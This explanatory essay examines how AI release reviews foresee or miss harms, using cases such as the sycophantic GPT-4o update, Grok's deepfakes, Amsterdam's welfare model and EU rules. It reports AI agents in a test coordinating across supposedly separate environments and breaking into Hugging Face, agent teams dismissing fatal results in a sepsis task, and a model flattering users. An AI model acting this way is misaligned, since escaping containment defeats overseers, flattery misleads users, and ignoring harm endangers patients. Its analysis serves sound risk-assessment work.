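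A map could have been more useful for showing why the user trial was the wrong test. The update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, so training on their clicks makes the model more agreeable, and an agreeable model may encourage someone to go through with a bad plan. The trial judged the update by the same clicks, so making the model too flattering would have improved the trial's results. A team could have noticed this in April 2025 by asking, for each harm on its map, which test would reveal it and whether the harm would raise or lower the result.

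The size of the change would have been much harder to predict. OpenAI had tested many of the adjustments separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A futures wheel with "we release the update" in the middle would not show how the adjustments interact. OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy in the finished model, which a fairly ordinary test would have done. The company promised to add such a test, and to treat problems of behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good.

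It's unclear whether OpenAI should simply have listened to its testers, because it doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and if testers felt uneasy about every one, their unease was little help in identifying a bad one. If the testers had written down a specific worry before each launch, OpenAI could have counted how many came true.

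OpenAI also found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and admitted that this had not been a primary focus. A map might have drawn attention to this use, which a test of the model leaves out. Flattery is a much more serious fault when people ask a model whether to leave their job than when they use it to write code. The second-order harm is plausible, but its size is unknown because OpenAI's accounts describe the model's answers and the risks they raised without measuring what people did after reading them.

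### A risk that xAI had rated "low"

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, a sister company of the social network X. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how Grok's image features grew. In March 2025, X users could start requesting images by tagging @Grok, an account that replies in the same thread. About a month later they could ask it to edit existing images, and in July a new model made edited faces look more like the originals. On 23 and 24 December, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures posted on X, including those posted by other people. Within days, users were making sexualised images of real people, including many women and some children.

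The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, estimated the number of images at about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, or about 11,000 an hour, including more than 23,000 images of children. News reports gave a lower figure of 1.8 million for roughly the same period, or about 7,000 an hour. The Canadian regulator takes no position on the exact number, but notes that the companies did not deny that the images existed.

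xAI had named this harm before it happened. Its privacy impact assessment, a study of how a product could affect people's privacy, said that someone could use the model to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk because of the existing safeguards. One of these limited how much people could do without logging in, so that xAI could trace misuse to an account and ban its owner. This might work against a few determined offenders. The assessment did not consider that a large number of people might do it at once.

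The companies also left gaps between their assessments. xAI did not assess the @Grok account separately because it saw the account as another way to reach existing services. X Corp., which runs X, had assessed the December 2024 image model but did not add the July 2025 model to its assessment until March 2026, after the scandal. The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found no assessment of Grok in the three annual reports X has produced. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk".

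xAI had therefore foreseen the harm, at least on paper, but hadn't established whether its safeguards would hold if many people tried to get past them. Vergnolle argues that guardrails were removed, or never built, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If so, somebody overruled the concern. Vergnolle also cites reports that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. This suggests that safety was a low priority, but it doesn't prove that anyone considered this particular harm and decided to accept it.

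### From one image to millions

xAI was correct that @Grok processed no new kinds of data. A map would have started from what had changed for people. An image made in the separate Grok app stayed private unless the user shared a link, whereas @Grok posted its answer where everyone in the thread could see it. Other users could then copy the request, and the victim's friends or colleagues might see the result. These consequences come from giving the same model a new audience, so testing the model alone would miss them.

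Even a low failure rate can also let through many harmful images if enough people try to make them. Suppose the safeguards fail once in every thousand attempts (an invented figure). They would let through one harmful image every ten days at 100 attempts a day, but 10,000 images a day at 10 million attempts a day. xAI's assessment looked for ways to make misuse less likely, but a release team also needs to ask how many people will try and what would lead more people to join in.

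Red-teaming can test directly, without a futures wheel, whether a model will produce a sexualised picture of a real person on request, because this basic harm is a first-order consequence. Some users evaded the safeguards with innocent-looking wording, which competent red-teamers routinely try. A map would have added to red-teaming by helping reviewers anticipate the public posting of the pictures and the imitation that followed.

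Even so, a team that waited until December and mapped only the new button might have missed the main route to abuse. The button sent people to Grok's own website, but most of the reported abuse went through the @Grok account, which had been able to edit images since about April. The button may have drawn attention to this existing feature, but the Canadian findings don't fully explain the timing. It would have been better to draw the map in spring 2025, when the account gained image editing. But the main outcry came about eight months later, so a reviewer who checked that map after six months might have counted its most important entry as a false alarm.

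### What regulators have found so far

X and xAI say they began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January xAI blocked the @Grok account from making sexualised images of identifiable people and limited its image tools to paying users. On 14 January it extended the block to the rest of Grok. X Corp. told the Canadian regulator that violations fell by about half, but didn't give the original number. AI Forensics found a larger change. More than half of its sample of about 20,000 images from late December showed people in minimal clothing, and Computer Weekly reports that 81% of those people appeared to be women. By 13 and 14 January the share of images showing minimal clothing had dropped to nearly 10%. Minimal clothing is a broader category than sexualised deepfakes, so the two declines aren't directly comparable.

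In June 2026 the Canadian regulator found that both companies had broken privacy law. It concluded that "with forethought and anticipation" they could have built a safer tool at a similar cost, and recommended that they suspend the image tool until they could show that the safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and refused to suspend the tool. They agreed to annual outside audits and to a recommendation for a formal process to anticipate privacy problems with new products, though they said they already had such processes. The regulator can't enforce any of this because it has no power to issue orders, according to its news release *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

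Two other investigations are examining how well the companies anticipated harms. In January, the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. In early December, Vergnolle described that investigation as still under way. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, is investigating whether X carried out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content. It narrowed the case in October to duties concerning illegal content and has made no finding yet, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). xAI falls outside Ofcom's jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert.

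### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's city government, by contrast, stopped its system before it became permanent. Caseworkers there check each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of those investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

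The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the most detailed account, from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. Its designers trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. They tested it for bias, and the city assessed its effects on human rights. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved.

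The Participation Council, a committee of 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates, met city staff three times from the autumn of 2021. Its feedback led the city to use fewer variables and to drop some that could introduce bias. But in March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

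Arithmetic partly supports the council. City staff flagged about 7% of people for investigation, which would be 70 out of 1,000 applications. If only 30 of the 1,000 were fraudulent, at least 40 investigations would find no fraud, however accurate the model was. But the city was also looking for mistakes that weren't fraud, so some of those 40 investigations might still have been justified.

### Bias in one direction, then the other

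The city went ahead and tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
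| Of people who needed no investigation, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of people flagged, share flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch people on the first three measures and against Dutch people on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted the burden of wrongful investigations to fall equally on each group. On that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people than Dutch people, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

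To correct the model, the city looked at past applications that had needed investigation and gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. In tests, this removed most of the bias by nationality. The City of Amsterdam wrote in a public register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at choosing cases.

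Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned in a letter that the correction could leave other unfairness in place. A model that was fair to migrants overall might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and these biases would be hard to detect.

From June to August 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, while the chance that one was justified barely changed. Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations to the city setting the threshold for flagging someone too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, a far higher share than in real life.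 Lighthouse finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Some of that reversal could be chance. Suppose the applicants were 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the women and 82 of the men. That is a 22% difference, but it amounts to only 18 people, and a fair system could easily produce a gap of that size. The actual numbers may have been larger or smaller. Staff wanted to test for about another year, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, ended the project, which had cost roughly €535,000.

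### Who was right about Smart Check?

The pilot worked as a trial should, because the city tested repeatedly for discrimination, which people had named as a risk, and stopped when the results were bad. But unlike in the earlier tests, the people the model flagged over those three months faced real investigations.

The critics' forecasts are harder to score. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, said afterwards that possible discrimination was one reason for opposing the pilot, and the variables the council asked the city to drop suggest that bias came up at the time. But a forecast that the model may discriminate would have come true whether the model was biased against migrants, Dutch people, men or women. Nobody seems to have predicted that correcting the bias against one group would be followed by bias against another.

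De Zwart's warning was more specific and partly correct. Lighthouse found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew after the correction. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. A map with "we correct for nationality" in the middle could have prompted someone to ask whose scores would change. The team could then have rerun the bias test for every group it had data on, as Lighthouse later did with the city's help.

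A map might also have improved the decision to stop. The city went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were biased against women and Dutch people. One of the data scientists, Loek Berkers, objected that this was "a bit like no decision". On a second map, with "we cancel Smart Check" in the middle, the caseworkers' bias would have appeared in the first ring, and somebody would have had to propose a remedy. By the time the investigation appeared in 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

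The council's main objection was that it was wrong to run this experiment on people who depend on welfare, and the city overruled the council. A more accurate map would not have answered that objection, because it was not a forecast. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's elected city council, learned of the pilot only in the month officials had originally planned to start it. She later argued that the careful procedures had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified at all.

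### When the harm arises between agents

Some harms appear only when many copies of a model work at the same time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident and found that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had been communicating and coordinating. A test of one agent could not have revealed this. A consequence map drawn just before release would not have helped either, because the harm happened during testing. OpenAI would have had to map the consequences of running the evaluation.

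A controlled experiment shows a less noticeable way for groups of agents to go wrong. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers doing the same work. In one task, the agents used synthetic records to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

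No program could keep to the budget and also treat every patient with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget for 100 patients covered only 14 treatments, but 28 of the patients had sepsis. A program that kept to the budget would miss at least half of them, and each missed case was fatal.

Teams made the more dangerous choice much more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so a developer can't assume that a model that behaves well in one team will behave well in another.

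Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the difference to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they noticed a harmful result, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. This doesn't explain the July break-in, where the agents cooperated, but both cases show that testing a single agent reveals little about how a group will behave.

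Two of the remedies, group chats and having agents review each other's work, did not reliably close the gap. A written statement of the system's safety requirements helped only modestly and inconsistently on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy combined that document with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any agent's code. People may not behave like these agents, but xAI and X Corp. left a similar gap when neither properly assessed what @Grok would do on X. A consequence map could fail in the same way if nobody is responsible for its entries.

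### The cases side by side

These cases are documented in detail because something went wrong badly enough for someone to investigate, or because a city was unusually willing to share its records. They therefore can't show how often reviews miss harms or how often a consequence map would catch them.

| Case | What the developer tested | Who had named the harm | How it got past review | What a map could have added |
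|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Skills, safety, hands-on use, a small user trial | OpenAI staff, in general terms | Mainly untested; testers' vaguer doubts overruled | A warning that flattery would improve the trial's results |
| Grok image editing, December 2025 | Privacy assessments and safeguards, with no separate assessment of @Grok | xAI, which rated the risk "low" | Mainly untested; possibly overruled | Public posting, imitation and mass use |
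| Smart Check pilot, 2023 | Bias on past applications, then a live pilot | The Participation Council and de Zwart | The pilot caught the bias; the city had overruled the objection to running it | Effects of the correction on other groups, and of going back to caseworkers |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | The harm arose during a test | Unclear for coordinated action | Unclear | Possible contact between agents, if OpenAI had mapped the evaluation itself |

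## How have earlier forecasts of AI's effects on society held up?

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, which announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, lists four possible misuses of the model: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. GPT-2 could write about a page of coherent text, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. Because of its worries about misuse, OpenAI at first released only a small version. The list is nearly eight years old, which makes it one of the few written forecasts about a particular AI system that anyone can compare with later events.

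### What became of the fears about GPT-2?

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, and looked for misuse between releases. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how they monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had started it, so the warning may have given some people the idea.

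In November, all four entries looked like false alarms, though not simply because the model was too weak. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also trained the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

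Holding back the full model doesn't explain much of the lack of observed misuse either. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August, and from then on anyone could download the second-largest version. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that readers gave that version's text 6.72 out of 10 for credibility, hardly less than the 6.91 they gave the full model's. OpenAI could also have missed misuse by governments. It knew that several had experimented with language models, but governments are unlikely to discuss their plans on public forums. Amateurs probably hadn't misused the model yet, but nobody had measured misuse by governments.

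Inconvenience is a better explanation. Solaiman and colleagues found that GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages reliably. They couldn't say when, but they expected this inconvenience to encourage someone to build an easy-to-use public service for generating text, which unskilled people could misuse. This is a better forecast than the original list because it includes a cause that people could watch for.

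ChatGPT provided such a service in November 2022. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence operations had used its models, apparently without gaining a much larger audience. The false bug reports sent to curl were a kind of automated spam, and Grok's users produced millions of fake, abusive pictures once they could request one with just a short public reply. GPT-2 wrote text, so the pictures match the 2019 list only loosely.

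Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement, looked back at it in *Import AI 375* (2024). In a passage that Willison quotes in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark draws a comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. The 2019 list gave no dates. Its entries would have failed with a deadline of one year, but most would have passed with a deadline of seven.

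OpenAI also listed benefits, including AI writing assistants and more capable chatbots, and these arrived too. But the cover letters on Freelancer lost their value because a writing assistant worked well. The announcement predicted that people would have to become more sceptical of online text, but only because some of it would be fake. A team that had mapped the consequences of the benefits as well as the misuses might have asked how writing assistants would affect honest letters.

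### Deepfakes in elections

A *deepfake* is a realistic fake video, recording or picture made with AI. In Nieman Lab's *How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?* (2019), the researchers Nicholas Diakopoulos and Deborah Johnson published seven scenarios for the coming presidential election. The journal version, *Anticipating and addressing the ethical implications of deepfakes* (2021), has eight. They wanted each scenario to be plausible and asked readers how to make it less probable, so they weren't claiming that any of them would happen. Comparing the scenarios with later events still shows which parts of the problem they had imagined correctly:

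| Scenario from 2019 | Closest later event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's campaign fakes a recording of a debate moderator helping Biden, and Trump pulls out of later debates | Trump refused to take part in an October 2020 debate because the organisers had moved it online | Did not happen |
| A fake video of a trusted leader sends Black voters to the wrong polling places | In January 2024, automated calls in an imitation of Biden's voice discouraged New Hampshire Democrats from voting in the primary | Something similar happened with little visible effect, since Biden won easily |
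| Fake witnesses accuse a candidate of adultery in closed Facebook groups | None known | Not measured, because outsiders can't see closed groups |
| A foreign power uses fake sexual pictures to blackmail people into not voting | No known election case, but Grok's users made sexualised pictures of strangers on a huge scale | Not measured for elections |

A scorer could easily give the debate scenario too much credit. Trump did pull out of a debate, but no deepfake caused it, so the match is a coincidence. The blackmail scenario was right about the technique, including the use of photos from social media, but wrong about the setting. A company that thought the scenario was only about elections might have protected voters before the election but failed to protect other people after it.

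Seth Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites Kreps and Kriner's 2023 article *How AI Threatens Democracy* as an example of work that overestimated how much synthetic content would do, and how soon. For a more sober view of the 2024 elections, it points to Simon, McBride and Altay's essay *AI's Impact on Elections Is Being Overblown*. Sarah Kreps had also led the credibility tests of GPT-2, which measured only whether readers believed an article. To change an election, the article would also have to reach enough undecided voters and outweigh everything else they heard.

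Deepfakes may have reduced trust in elections even if they had little effect on votes. In the blackmail scenario, Diakopoulos and Johnson expected the threats to keep few people from voting. They thought the greater damage would come afterwards, when the public learned of the threats and began to doubt the result. Counting deepfakes and their viewers doesn't measure this loss of trust. Researchers would need to measure trust before and after an election, and separate the effect of deepfakes from that of politicians who claim, without using AI, that elections are rigged.

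### A checklist from DeepMind

Laura Weidinger's group at the AI company DeepMind published a much broader forecast, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, in 2021 and a shorter version in 2022. The 2021 paper covers six areas: discrimination and hate speech, leaks of sensitive information, misinformation, malicious use, harm from interacting with chatbots, and environmental and economic harm.

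As *The AI risk repository* (2024) shows, the taxonomy labels each risk as either observed or anticipated. This helps with scoring, because a scorer can leave out harms already on record, such as hate speech and worse performance in some languages. Five of the anticipated risks can be compared with newer evidence:

| Anticipated risk | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with code for cyberattacks | Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used its coding tool against about 30 targets | Happened |
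| Material harm from false information, for example in medicine or law | Reports of nonexistent flaws swamped curl's security team | Similar harm, in another field |
| Overreliance on human-like chatbots | OpenAI found far more people asking ChatGPT for personal advice | The behaviour grew, but the harm is not measured here |
| More inequality and worse jobs | Research published in 2025 found no change in overall hiring or wages on Freelancer in the first months | No overall effect in one early case |
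| Damage to creative economies | Huge numbers of AI-generated songs reach streaming services | Partly happened; lost income not measured |

A lenient scorer could count four of the five forecasts as correct, while a strict one might accept only the one about cyberattacks. They would disagree about the curl case, for example, because curl's developers didn't believe the false reports. Weidinger's group was thinking of someone who believes a false statement and acts on it, such as a patient who takes the wrong medicine. Protecting curl's developers requires a limit on submissions as well as a more accurate model.

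The cyberattack entry is also easier to count as correct than it looks. It was listed under malicious use, which involves a person who wants to do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any such person directing them. A security team that planned only for malicious users would have expected cyberattacks, but not from this kind of attacker.

None of the five entries specifies a date, size or place. That is reasonable for a checklist, which a release team can use to see whether it has forgotten a whole category. But without those details, even a high hit rate wouldn't show that the list's writers could predict the effects of a particular product.

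### What did NeurIPS authors predict?

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring an impact statement with every submitted paper. It asked for "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2021), and gave little further guidance. That wording didn't require a time horizon or a probability. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that the requirement didn't apply to them.

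*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) compares the NeurIPS rule with similar schemes, such as the ethics boards that approve experiments on people. The rule was unusually broad, since it covered later uses of the research and both good and bad effects. It also applied after researchers had finished their work, when they had little reason to change it.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements to see how specific they were, how uncertain they sounded, whether they described good or bad effects, and which subjects they raised, such as privacy, jobs and the environment. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) added a dataset of all 1,898 statements, so that others could compare them by research field, country and type of employer. These studies describe what people wrote but could not test whether it was true, because the statements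 were only about a year old.

The dataset would now be useful for a backtest. The statements are public and dated, and nobody chose them because something later went wrong. A researcher could draw a random sample, set aside the statements too vague to check, and compare the rest with what happened. The share set aside would also be worth knowing. Tracing effects would be the hard part, because most papers improve a method slightly and never lead to a product, so it would make sense to start with papers that companies later used.

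### Two effects that somebody has measured

The comparisons so far start from forecasts, and so can't find harms that no forecaster mentioned. Starting from a measured effect and looking for earlier warnings avoids this problem. Two good candidates come from music and science:

| | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI music generators | People upload vast numbers of songs (measured on Deezer) | Fraudsters use bots to play them (measured on Deezer) | Musicians earn less (not measured) |
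| AI tools for research | Scientists save time (reported in a survey) | Untested hypotheses pile up (reported, but the cause is uncertain) | Discovery speeds up less than expected (not measured) |

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that on peak days they make up more than half of all new music. In January 2025 the figure was 10,000 a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*. Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that share still holds, genuine listening to AI music could make up as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

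Fraudulent royalties paid to fake artists reduce what real musicians earn, because streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, as WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains. Deezer withholds royalties from streams it identifies as manipulated, so it may have prevented most of this third step on its service.

In 2021, Weidinger's group named damage to creative work, but mainly imagined AI-generated works competing with human ones. Even Deezer's staff, who could see the uploads, first wondered whether they had found a new musical scene or a change in young people's taste, one of them told GBH (*AI-generated music is here to stay*, 2025). A map that listed "listeners switch to AI music" would have identified the right victims but the wrong cause of harm. It would have led a company to label songs, which Deezer does, but perhaps not to look for bots.

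These are Deezer's own figures, and Deezer sells the detection technology behind them. They also leave out any AI tracks the detector misses. Asking listeners wouldn't give an accurate count either. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data showed that 57% of people did have some.

The effect on science is less certain. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for about 41% of them and shrunk for 25%. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) adds that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

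The scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. Tighter budgets could also lengthen a backlog. A longer backlog isn't necessarily harmful, since a laboratory with more good ideas can choose better ones. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study hadn't looked at the quality of the hypotheses. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which may be the more important effect.

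Several people had predicted something like this. Codreanu and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 that warned of a strain on peer review and validation. The essay behind *How AI could slow scientific progress* gets closer to the mechanism, comparing AI that speeds up the production of research to extra lanes on a highway where the delay comes from a toll booth. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* also described a validation bottleneck in July 2026, but only two months before the survey came out, by which time researchers could already see the problem in their own laboratories.

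The highway comparison needs no special knowledge of AI. A team could reach the same conclusion by writing "scientists produce hypotheses faster" in the first ring and asking who has to deal with them next. The same question would reveal the problem for curl's bug reports and the insurers' appeals staff. In each case AI speeds up one step, and work piles up at the next, where people are still slow. A small team has a fair chance of foreseeing this kind of second-order consequence.

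### Do forecasters dwell on the worst cases?

Critics object that *anticipatory ethics*, the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems in advance, comes to focus on catastrophe. According to Lazar, scholars who discuss the effects of powerful AI have to assume that AI is or will soon be powerful, which sounds like the industry's own advertising, and some then overcompensate by predicting terrible outcomes. Critics say this takes attention away from people AI already harms. It also offers no guidance for the likelier futures in which society changes a great deal but survives.

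A second objection is that forecasters treat a technology's effects as if the technology alone determined them. Lazar's examples include the early fear that the internet would inevitably trap everyone in political echo chambers, and the belief that targeted advertising would let companies control people. That belief came partly from trusting the claims of people who sold advertisements, and research later found that such advertising has modest effects at most.

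Lazar replies that forecasters can avoid both problems by making narrower claims. They should take a plausible extension of today's AI, place it in today's institutions, and ask which outcomes it makes more likely. For example, a few large platform companies already have great power over their users, and AI agents that act on people's behalf may concentrate power further if they enter that market. Lazar presents this as one pressure among several and doesn't predict who will win. Lazar also rejects the idea that attention to future harms must draw attention away from present ones, because whether one cause helps or hinders another is an empirical question.

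The record gives each side some support. The election scenarios all describe dramatic deceptions with a villain and a crisis, whereas the effects measured since then include unplayed songs and untested hypotheses. But DeepMind's list included both observed and anticipated harms, so a forecast can also cover harms that are already happening. A release team could follow that example by labelling each entry on its map as observed or anticipated.

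However, a review limited to claims narrow enough to score would leave out some useful ones. For example, "Agents may concentrate power" is too vague to score, but it helps a team decide what to worry about.

### When people listen to the warning

Lazar thinks some warnings look exaggerated now because they helped prevent harm. Researchers showed early on that machine learning could discriminate against minorities when organisations used it carelessly to make decisions about people. The harm so far has been smaller than readers of that research might have feared. Lazar attributes this largely to the researchers, who exposed the biases, proposed remedies and argued against using systems that nobody could fix.

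This is plausible, and Amsterdam's decision to drop Smart Check fits it. But Lazar doesn't measure how much harm there would have been without the warnings. Slow adoption might explain part of the gap between predicted and actual harm, or the original fears might have been too strong. Forecasts can't be tested if every harm that fails to appear is counted as a success for whoever predicted it.

The explanation is more convincing when someone can identify a specific precaution and a place that didn't take it. For example, researchers could compare the money lost to fake streams on Deezer with losses at a service that doesn't filter them. The public release of GPT-2's second-largest version allowed a rough comparison, which suggested that holding back the full model had made little difference.

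A company can prepare for this problem by writing two probabilities for each entry, one if it does nothing and one if it takes a precaution. Suppose the insurance-appeals team estimates a 21% chance of longer waits if it releases the tool without limits and an 8% chance if it caps the number of appeals per week. The team imposes the cap, and waits stay the same. That result is consistent with both estimates, so one entry can't show whether the cap worked.

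More entries help only if the company takes no precaution for some of them. With 50 entries like this one and a precaution for each, the team should expect 4 of the harms to occur (50 × 0.08), compared with 10 or 11 without precautions (50 × 0.21). If 4 do occur, the precautions may have worked as planned, or they may have been useless and the real risk 8% all along. To tell which, the team needs entries for which the company took no precaution, perhaps because the harm was minor or the remedy too expensive. If about a fifth of those harms occur, the original estimates were sound, and the lower rate among the harms with precautions is good evidence that the precautions helped, provided that the two groups are otherwise similar.

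## When does a consequence map change a release decision?

In 2025, several AI developers couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The developers had already made *if-then commitments*, which require a company to add certain protections if a model might have a certain dangerous capability.

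A consequence map includes such commitments only if somebody adds them. Without them, a team can foresee a problem and carry on regardless. The video-game teams that held pre-mortems often predicted that their games would be too complicated, but few simplified the games.

### What do current rules require?

The European Union comes closest to requiring a consequence map, in its 2025 Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The Act's duties for these developers are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

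Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. That part applies only to companies with the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 of them. Each company must list the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The list must always include attacks or accidents with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear materials, loss of control over the model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company develops scenarios and models the risk by "specifying pathways" through which it could arise. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

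So the Code does require developers to trace chains of events and consider whether one risk could set off others. But they start from a list of risks and work out how the model might cause them, whereas a futures wheel starts from the release and works outwards. A developer who starts from "cyberattack" may find many ways the model could cause one without ever considering that employers might stop trusting cover letters. The Code's examples include risks to economic security, so a developer could add this one to the list. However, a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and writing a cover letter hardly needs those. The chapter also covers models rather than the products that other companies build with them, so it would not apply to Freelancer.

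Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies and some private companies to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. They must state which groups the system is likely to affect, what harms each group might suffer, and what they will do if those harms occur. The duty falls on *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, although Bengio and colleagues describe it as a duty of developers. Making deployers responsible is sensible because a city knows its own welfare office better than a software supplier does. But Article 27 doesn't oblige deployers to work out what each harm would lead to.

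The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the application of Article 27 until 2 December 2027. The same regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets deployers copy in relevant parts of their data protection assessments and requires the EU's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire. These changes will save work, but copying could also carry over the older document's omissions, such as the public replies that xAI's privacy assessment left out. In the insurance example, a data protection assessment would naturally focus on the patients who upload their records and could miss those who wait longer, who may never have given the company any data.

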